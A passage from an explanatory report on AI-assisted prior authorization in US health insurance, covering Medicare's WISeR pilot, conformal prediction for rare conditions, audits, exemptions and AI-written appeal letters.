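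Debby Day, the former Cigna medical director, said her bosses pressed her to review cases too quickly. Reports of brief reviews for PxDx and ALERT, and of naviHealth's targets for its staff, suggest similar pressure.

Productivity targets like these affect patients with rare conditions most, because reviewers can often recognize common cases quickly. They can also discourage reviewers from calling the patient's specialist, which may be the only way to learn why the usual criteria don't fit. Judging by the summaries and the California and Washington texts, none of the laws in the table sets a minimum review time or bans productivity targets.

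*AI Use in Prior Authorization* (Kannry, Koski and Toscos, 2026) uses an invented case to illustrate the value of a conversation. An 86-year-old woman needs to replace a broken motorized wheelchair. A mostly automated process denies the request, first because she hasn't tried a cane or had recent physical therapy, and later because she already has a wheelchair. When her doctor speaks to a person, the insurer approves the request immediately, but by then she has fallen and broken her hip.

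Human review takes time, and the delay can harm patients even when the reviewer makes the right decision. Kannry and colleagues cite a review of 25 studies of prior authorization, 20 of which reported delays or gaps in treatment. If software refers most rare cases to human reviewers, patients with rare conditions will wait longest.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is testing human review of AI-assisted decisions through WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run until the end of 2031. Each state has one technology company handling its reviews.

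The pilot covers 13 services in original Medicare that CMS considers prone to fraud, waste or overuse. They include steroid injections for back pain, surgery for spinal fractures, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some areas, skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. The concern has some basis, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700 percent in two years.

A clinic can ask for approval before treatment, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Software can approve a request, but a human clinician must review any refusal. If the company refuses, the clinic can resubmit the request with more evidence as many times as it likes, and can ask to speak to a clinician. It can't appeal a refused request directly. It first has to provide the treatment, submit the bill and wait for Medicare to deny the claim, and few patients would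 risk an expensive operation without knowing whether Medicare will pay.

Jeremy Friese, who runs Oklahoma's contractor, Humata Health, said in HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) that "a specialized clinician" always makes the final decision. His promise sounds stronger than the rule, but a specialist in back surgery may not know an unusual disease that affects the spine.

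The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). CMS also lowers their pay if they score badly on measures such as accuracy and speed, but only by 5 to 10 percent, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit.

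These penalties may be too weak if few people challenge a refusal. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 procedures that cost $5,000 each and receives 10 percent of the savings (the cost and percentage are invented). If 15 patients eventually get the procedure covered and the other 85 give up, the company earns $42,500. The largest quality penalty would reduce this to $38,250. The clinicians who review refusals are not independent, because they work for the company or its partners.

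### What happened in WISeR's first months

In a June 2026 investigation for KFF Health News, Tahir found delays and apparent errors. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, said that approval and payment for spinal fracture surgery were taking six to eight weeks. In one request, he recorded four times that the patient had no numbness, but the reviewer refused the surgery because of numbness. An Arizona doctor who requested an injection in a patient's neck received a refusal that discussed the middle of the back.

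Doctors suspected that AI had invented or garbled these details, but a hurried person could make the same mistakes. Friese said he had not heard of any such AI errors. If a clinician did review both refusals, as the rules require, the clinician missed mistakes that anyone could have found by reading the request. Noticing that a rare disease makes the usual criteria inappropriate would be much harder.

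Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center that runs the pilot, did not directly address the suspected AI errors. He said the agency appreciated feedback, that the payment backlogs in Arizona "are currently being resolved," and that the pilot aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. Friese said Humata immediately approves 88 percent of the requests whose clinical data support approval. By that measure, the other 12 percent of those requests still have to wait for a human reviewer.

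The first batch of records EFF published, in September, shows that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one request went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS says decisions should take 72 hours. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not fully tested. It planned to approve every request until the software was ready.

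On October 27, Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced the release of more than 800 further pages. They include letters from CMS to four of the six companies:

| Company | State | What CMS raised | What the company replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
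| Zyter | Arizona | It had sent no decision letters | The problems were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Its online portal missed an extended deadline | No written reply in the release |

A denial letter that gives no reasons defeats the purpose of human review, even if a clinician studied the case, because the patient's doctor can't tell what to correct. This matters most when the doctor needs to explain an unusual condition.

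Washington's figures attracted the most attention. Madley and Wolf (2026), who campaign against the use of AI to deny care, reported in *New Report* that one company approved only 47 percent of the requests it decided through March 30. The *WISeR snapshot report* from Senator Cantwell's office used data from 16 hospitals in the state and found that patients were waiting two to four times longer to complete the affected procedures.

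The approval rate doesn't show that the refusals were wrong. CMS chose these services because it thought doctors overused them. Many clinics were also new to the process and may have sent incomplete requests. Resubmissions could also lower the rate. If a clinic receives two refusals for missing documents and then an approval, only a third of the decisions are approvals, even though the patient gets the treatment. Hanson points out that the letters don't show what happened to individual patients or whether anyone lost necessary care.

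According to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), CMS says that clinicians decide when to recommend against payment and that the pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers. The records contain little showing how carefully clinicians make those decisions. A useful test would be to measure how often they overrule the software and how long they spend on each refusal.

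Congress may end the WISeR pilot before better data are available. A House committee approved a ban on funding it in June 2026, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. The current temporary spending law, which leaves the pilot running, expires on December 11.

### Does any of this concern unusual patients?

Very little of the WISeR evidence concerns unusual patients. Most of the patients in the published accounts have back pain or spinal fractures, which are common in older people. The published figures cover requests, refusals and waiting times, and none compare rare diagnoses with common ones. A few of the 13 services under WISeR, such as phrenic nerve stimulators, are for unusual patients. These stimulators help some people breathe when damage to the brain stem or upper spinal cord stops the normal signals to the diaphragm. Nobody has published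 separate results for these few services.

That could change if the pilot grows. A CMS planning document from June 2025, obtained by EFF, lists services the agency might add later, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and drugs without public coverage criteria. Many patients with rare diseases rely on such drugs. Without published criteria, the decision would depend heavily on what the company's reviewer knows about the disease.

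## Which other safeguards would catch errors on unusual cases?

Software can abstain, leaving cases it is unsure of to a person. This could prevent most of its errors on rare conditions, but only if it refers the right cases and the people who review them make fewer mistakes than the software would. Other safeguards would find wrongful denials afterward or exempt some patients from prior authorization. Rare conditions make up so few requests that insurers could afford to handle them more carefully than the rest.

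### Referring uncertain cases to people

The simplest way to make software abstain is to set a confidence threshold. An insurer might let the software decide a request only if the software gives one answer a probability of at least 95 percent, and send all other requests to a reviewer. Raising the threshold reduces the software's errors but gives reviewers more work.

In the earlier example, 99,000 requests were for common conditions and 1,000 were for rare ones. If the software refers 80 percent of the rare cases and 2 percent of the common ones to people, they review 2,780 in all. The software still decides 200 rare cases and, at the same 30 percent error rate, gets 60 of them wrong. The total number of errors then depends on how well people judge the other 800 rare cases.

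| How the insurer decides the 1,000 rare cases | Software's errors | Reviewers' errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides all of them | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Software refers 800, and reviewers are always right | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Software refers 800, and reviewers get 15% wrong | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Software refers 800, and reviewers get 40% wrong | 60 | 320 | 380 |

Referring cases to reviewers increases errors if the reviewers are wrong more often than the software. The workload is modest, though. If a reviewer needs an hour for each rare case and 12 minutes for each common one, the referrals take about 1,200 hours, less than a year's work for one person.

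The hard part is getting the software to refer 80 percent of the rare cases. If it were as confident about rare cases as about common ones and referred only 2 percent of them, it would still make 294 errors. Models can be overconfident, as in the South Korean test, where they often answered "eligible" even though a necessary fact was missing.

An insurer could refer every request that has a catch-all diagnosis code, or every patient who resembles fewer than, say, 50 past patients, however confident the software is. Even a fixed-rule system like PxDx could apply the first rule. Neither rule would help a patient whose code wrongly names a common disease, because that request looks ordinary.

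### Conformal prediction

A confidence threshold doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. Conformal prediction is a method that does offer a guarantee, by returning a set of possible answers instead of one. It works like this:

1. Collect past cases with known right answers, leaving out any that the software learned from.
2. Give each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the software assigned to the right answer. A high score means the software did badly.
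3. Choose a threshold that about 90 percent of the scores don't exceed. With 999 past cases, it is the 900th smallest score, because (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and keep those that don't exceed the threshold.

The answers it keeps will include the right one at least 90 percent of the time on average, as long as new cases come from the same mix as the old ones.

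A coverage request either meets the criteria or doesn't. Suppose each answer's score is one minus its probability, and the software keeps answers that score no higher than 0.6. If the software gives "meets" a probability of 70 percent, "meets" scores 0.3 and "doesn't meet" scores 0.7. Only "meets" stays, so the software can approve the request. If the probability of "meets" is 55 percent, the scores are 0.45 and 0.55. Both answers stay, so a person decides.

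A 90 percent guarantee can allow the software to be wrong on more than 10 percent of the cases it decides alone. A set that contains both answers can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the cases that the software doesn't refer. If it refers half of the cases, it can be wrong on 20 percent of the others.

### Why an overall guarantee can miss rare groups

The guaranteed 90 percent hit rate is also an average over all patients. If 1 percent of requests concern rare conditions, an insurer could meet the guarantee with a hit rate of 91 percent for common conditions and zero for rare ones.

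*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) found a similar problem in software that identifies plants from photos. The data covered 1,081 species, many with only a handful of pictures. The paper compared three methods, all aiming for an overall hit rate of 90 percent.

| Method | Species with a hit rate below 50% | Average number of species listed per photo |
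|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 421 | 1.57 |
| One threshold, adjusted for how common each species is | 180 | 2.57 |
| A separate threshold for each species | 0 | 780 |

The adjustment divides the probability the software assigns to a species by how common that species is, so a rare species needs less evidence to stay on the list. Ding and colleagues also gave extra weight to 33 threatened species. This raised the hit rate for those species, made the lists slightly longer and had no visible effect on other species. An insurer could give extra weight to diseases for which a wrongful denial is most dangerous. The species counts in the table are rough because most species had fewer than ten test photos.

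Separate thresholds need enough past cases in every group: at least nine for a 90 percent guarantee, 19 for 95 percent and 99 for 99 percent. With only eight cases, the threshold for a 90 percent guarantee would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the method has to keep every answer. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) warns that thresholds based on few cases are also very noisy and often produce overly large sets of answers.

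Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, present a newer method that guarantees an average hit rate across groups, in which rare groups can count as much as common ones, or more. In one test on 330 plant species, they gave each of the 33 rarest species ten times the weight of any other. The standard method had a hit rate of 90 percent over all photos but only 66 percent on this weighted average. Their method raised the weighted average to about 90 percent. The guarantee still covers only an average, so the hit rate can be low for a few species if it is high enough for others.

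Large sets of possible answers are a bigger problem for identifying plants than they would be for coverage decisions. Looking through 780 species is impractical, but a coverage request has only two possible answers. If an insurer has too few past cases of a disease, the method keeps both answers and a person decides, which is probably what should happen. Separate thresholds may therefore suit insurers better than the plant results suggest.

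The method still requires identifying each patient's group, which is difficult if a patient's disease has no code. It also requires correct answers for the past cases. If an insurer uses its own past decisions, the guarantee only means that the software will usually match them. A new drug can also change the mix of requests, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

### Approve-only automation

Most payers already say their software can only approve requests or refer them to a person. With that design, a software error leads to a mistaken approval or an unnecessary referral, and a wrongful denial also requires a mistake by the person reviewing the request.

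Mello and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which insurers would have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess more complex requests without an AI summary of the file or a recommendation to deny. This would protect patients when a summary might leave out their most important evidence. But reading a 300-page record at two pages a minute takes two and a half hours, and Mello and colleagues accept that their proposal may save less time.

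The main objection to easy approvals is that they can lead health plans to pay for useless or even fraudulent care. In October 2026, six large employers, including Kraft Heinz and Ralph Lauren, sued UnitedHealth over its handling of their self-funded health plans. They accuse the company of improperly approving claims and charging undisclosed fees (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). The other four employers are Whirlpool, W.W. Grainger, Aramark and Sterling Jewelers (Goforth, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, others sue UnitedHealth for alleged improper handling of claims*). The accusations are unproven, and improper approvals could have causes other than software.

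An earlier case was explicitly about automation. Bloomberg Law's *Kraft Panel Sues Aetna for Health Plan Missteps, Claims Data* (2023) reports that Kraft Heinz's employee benefits committee sued Aetna, another insurer, for allegedly paying millions of dollars in improper claims, including thousands of duplicates, through an automatic process with no human review. In a self-funded plan, the employer pays for such mistakes, so the company that runs the plan has less reason to prevent them.

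Whether human review is worth its cost depends mostly on the price of the care. Suppose software wrongly approves 1 percent of requests and a nurse could catch every mistake for $30 a request. For a $1,000 scan, the mistakes cost an average of $10 a request, so it's cheaper to accept them. For a $100,000 drug, they cost an average of $1,000 a request, so the review is worth paying for. Insurers will therefore probably keep sending expensive drugs for rare diseases to human reviewers, even if they automate nearly everything else. They could also check a random sample of automatic approvals, which would reveal duplicates and fraud without delaying anyone's care.

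### Testing on rare cases before use

Before adopting a tool, an insurer could test it on requests that involve rare conditions, with specialists supplying the right answers. Mello and colleagues recommend checking whether a tool's training data match the insurer's own patients and plans. They would apply the most scrutiny to tools that could wrongly suggest a request doesn't qualify. They think one large insurer, which had adopted 1,000 AI tools, had too many to oversee meaningfully.

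Many rare diseases have too few patients for a useful test of an automated tool. If a tool makes no errors on 10 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent, using a 95 percent confidence limit. That limit falls to about 10 percent after 30 cases without an error, and to 1 percent after 300. An insurer that receives three requests a year for a disease would need 100 years to collect 300 cases.

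Insurers could get larger samples by grouping similar diseases or by pooling cases with other customers of the same vendor. Grouping works best for diseases that raise the same problem, such as those that share a catch-all code. A group that mixes easy and hard diseases could hide a high error rate on the hard ones, just as an overall average does.

Specialists could also invent cases to test the tool. For example, two patients might be identical except that only one has already tried the cheaper drug the criteria require, and a good tool should treat them differently. Invented cases are usually tidier than real records, so failing such a test is more informative than passing it.

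### Auditing denials that nobody appealed

An insurer or a regulator could pick denials at random, appealed or not, and ask specialists to judge them. The federal audit that found 13 percent of Medicare Advantage denials were wrong shows that this is feasible.

To cover rare conditions, auditors would have to deliberately select denials that involve them. Suppose 13 percent of denials for rare conditions are wrong and auditors want to estimate that rate with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. They would need to review about 175 denials for rare conditions. If rare conditions account for 1 percent of all denials, a random sample would have to include about 17,500 denials to find that many. At $300 a review, the targeted sample would cost about $52,500 and the random one about $5.25 million.

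An audit can help patients outside the sample too. If it finds a faulty rule or a programming error, the insurer can search for every other claim the same fault affected. Regulators would have to require this search, because an insurer that reopens old denials usually pays more.

### Reporting results by diagnosis

Regular reports would be cheaper than audits because nobody would have to reread the files. Insurers could publish denial and overturn rates for rare conditions next to those for common ones. Mello and colleagues also want regulators to require insurers to disclose which AI tools they used, how they used them and what the results were. If reports separated requests handled by software from the rest, regulators could see where to look for problems.

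Reports of denial rates wouldn't show which denials were wrong, so they could guide audits but not replace them. An insurer could also improve its figures by approving cheap tests for rare diseases while still refusing expensive drugs, unless it had to report the two separately. If only three people in a state have a disease, publishing their denial rate could identify them, so reports would have to combine small groups.

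### Automatic external review

Medicare Advantage's automatic outside review begins only after a patient has appealed to the insurer and lost. For rare conditions, the law could instead send every initial denial on medical grounds straight to an outside reviewer.

Limiting outside reviews to denials for rare conditions would keep them affordable. If the insurer in the example denies 12 percent of all requests and each review costs $500 (an invented price), reviewing the 120 denials for rare conditions would cost $60,000, compared with $6 million for all 12,000 denials.

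An insurer might approve some weak requests to avoid the fee and paperwork of outside review. The review also delays the decision, so urgent cases would need a short deadline or temporary coverage. It helps only if the outside reviewer knows more about the disease than the insurer's doctor did.

### Panels of rare-disease specialists

Insurers could share a panel of specialists to judge disputed cases. In UCB's *Taking Policy Action on Rare Disease in the United States*, a group of experts similarly recommends that the doctor who speaks for the insurer be a true peer of the patient's doctor, such as another geneticist. One of the experts, Christina Grant, who treats children with rare metabolic diseases, says conversations between such peers would help a lot but are difficult to arrange. UCB, a drug maker, organized and paid for the project but says it did not influence the recommendations.

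Specialists who could review disputed requests are scarce. The United States had only about 1,240 certified medical geneticists in 2020, and more than 30 million Americans have a rare disease. If 1 in 100 of those patients had a disputed request each year, each geneticist would have to review about 240 a year, or roughly one every working day. This would leave geneticists less time for patients, some of whom already wait months or years for a diagnosis.

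Many people with rare diseases see neurologists, immunologists or cancer specialists rather than geneticists, so a panel could include them too. UCB's experts also suggest making it easier for specialists to practice across state lines, mainly so they can treat more patients remotely. A panel could save time by writing down its reasoning whenever it decides a new kind of case. Insurers could then add the decision to their coverage criteria, and the next patient with the same disease might not need the panel.

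### Exempting patients from prior authorization

Insurers can prevent some wrong refusals by requiring approval for fewer services. In May 2026, UnitedHealthcare (2026) announced that by the end of the year it would remove two-thirds of its prior authorization requirements for members under 18 in its commercial and Medicaid plans. The change covers some imaging, sleep studies, routine outpatient tests and certain procedures the company consistently approves. It also ends some reviews of where a patient receives care, and waives approval for certain procedures at leading children's hospitals.

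This should help some children with rare diseases, who often need many scans and specialist visits. But UnitedHealthcare will still require approval for experimental treatments, specialty drugs and other complex care, where patients with unusual conditions tend to have the most trouble. The announcement doesn't mention genetic tests.

UnitedHealthcare did not disclose how many pediatric prior authorization requirements it had or which hospitals qualify, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealthcare to scale back pediatric prior auth requirements*. Removing two-thirds of the requirements could remove much more or much less than two-thirds of the requests. If the insurer already approves 98 percent of requests for a service, exempting 10,000 of them prevents only 200 denials, though it spares 10,000 families a wait.

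UnitedHealthcare is expanding its "Gold Card" program, which rewards medical groups that consistently follow evidence-based guidelines. UCB's experts support this kind of program, in which doctors with high approval rates can skip some reviews. But such programs might not reach the doctors who treat the most unusual patients, because a specialist whose patients rarely fit the usual criteria may have a low approval rate even if every request is justified.

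A more targeted exemption would cover people who are already doing well on a treatment. UCB's experts want insurers to honor approvals from a patient's previous insurer. They also support automatically exempting patients from having to try another drug first if they are stable, have already tried that drug or can't safely take it. This would have helped Deborah Sobel, who had avoided transfusions for about ten years when her new insurer refused to cover her drug.

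Approvals that last longer would also help, because a patient who renews less often has fewer chances of being wrongly denied. The insurer would take longer to notice that a drug had stopped working, but it could ask for a short progress report without suspending coverage.

Exemptions cost money when the treatment doesn't work. For very expensive drugs, insurers can share that risk with the manufacturer, which agrees to refund part of the price if patients don't improve. UCB's experts favor such agreements. They also want insurers to keep collecting evidence after a drug is approved and to use it to update their coverage rules. This may be the best compromise when a disease is too rare for a large trial, but someone still has to decide how much improvement counts as success.

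### AI tools for doctors and patients

Doctors and patients can use AI to write better requests and appeals. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Power to the Patients* (2025) describes three companies that offer such tools. Fight Health Insurance drafts requests and appeal letters free for patients, but charges medical practices and drug makers. Counterforce Health writes an appeal from the denial letter and insurance documents a patient uploads. Claimable began with rheumatology and later added weight-loss drugs.

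Tools that make appealing easier could matter a lot because so few people appeal. Suppose patients win 80 percent of their appeals against wrongful denials. If they appeal 10 percent of those denials, insurers correct 80 out of every 1,000. If a tool raises that share to 40 percent, insurers correct 320.

In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) tested how well three language models write prior authorization requests. They invented 45 patients in five specialties, including cancer and heart disease, and had each model write a letter for each patient. An automated system scored the 135 letters on medical accuracy, argument and completeness, followed by a manual check. Average scores ranged from 11.7 to 12 out of 12.

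The letters were much weaker on paperwork that the main score didn't cover:

| Item | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing code for the treatment | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| How long the approval should last | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Offer to speak with the insurer's doctor | 93% | 62% | 98% |

A missing billing code can delay a request or lead to a denial before anyone reads the medical argument. Ordinary software can add codes from the clinic's records, so this problem should be easy to fix. The offer of a conversation with the insurer's doctor is especially valuable when that doctor may not know the patient's disease.

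Awan and Raza did not give the models the insurers' criteria, so the models had to infer what an insurer would require. In 16 cases, the insurer required patients to try other treatments first. Claude fully addressed this requirement in 15 of them, Gemini in 14 and GPT-4o in 8. Models could do worse on rare diseases, because they may have few published policies to learn from.

The paper says that all three models lost points on four cases in which insurers' criteria were new or varied between insurers. Its own scores contradict this. Claude received full marks on 44 of the 45 cases, so all three models can have lost points on at most one case, a request for knee injections, for which insurers publish their criteria inconsistently.

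The high scores have other limits. The manual check corrected 62 scores, all upward, and did not look for scores that were too high. Awan and Raza found no invented medical facts, but they reviewed only five letters in detail, and the models had received all the facts they needed. With an incomplete record, a model might make up an earlier treatment or a study, which could damage the patient's case and the doctor's credibility. The test didn't focus on rare diseases or measure whether insurers would have approved the requests.

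If everyone's letters become more persuasive, insurers may respond with more automation. John Symons, who directs a center on technology and society at the University of Kansas, told Managed Healthcare Executive that AI letter-writing tools can "level the playing field" for patients. The article also raises the possibility that disputes will play out between insurers' AI and patients' AI with little human involvement. A patient with a rare disease could be harmed if insurers start to give less weight to well-written letters, because a letter is often the only place where her doctor can explain why the usual criteria don't fit.
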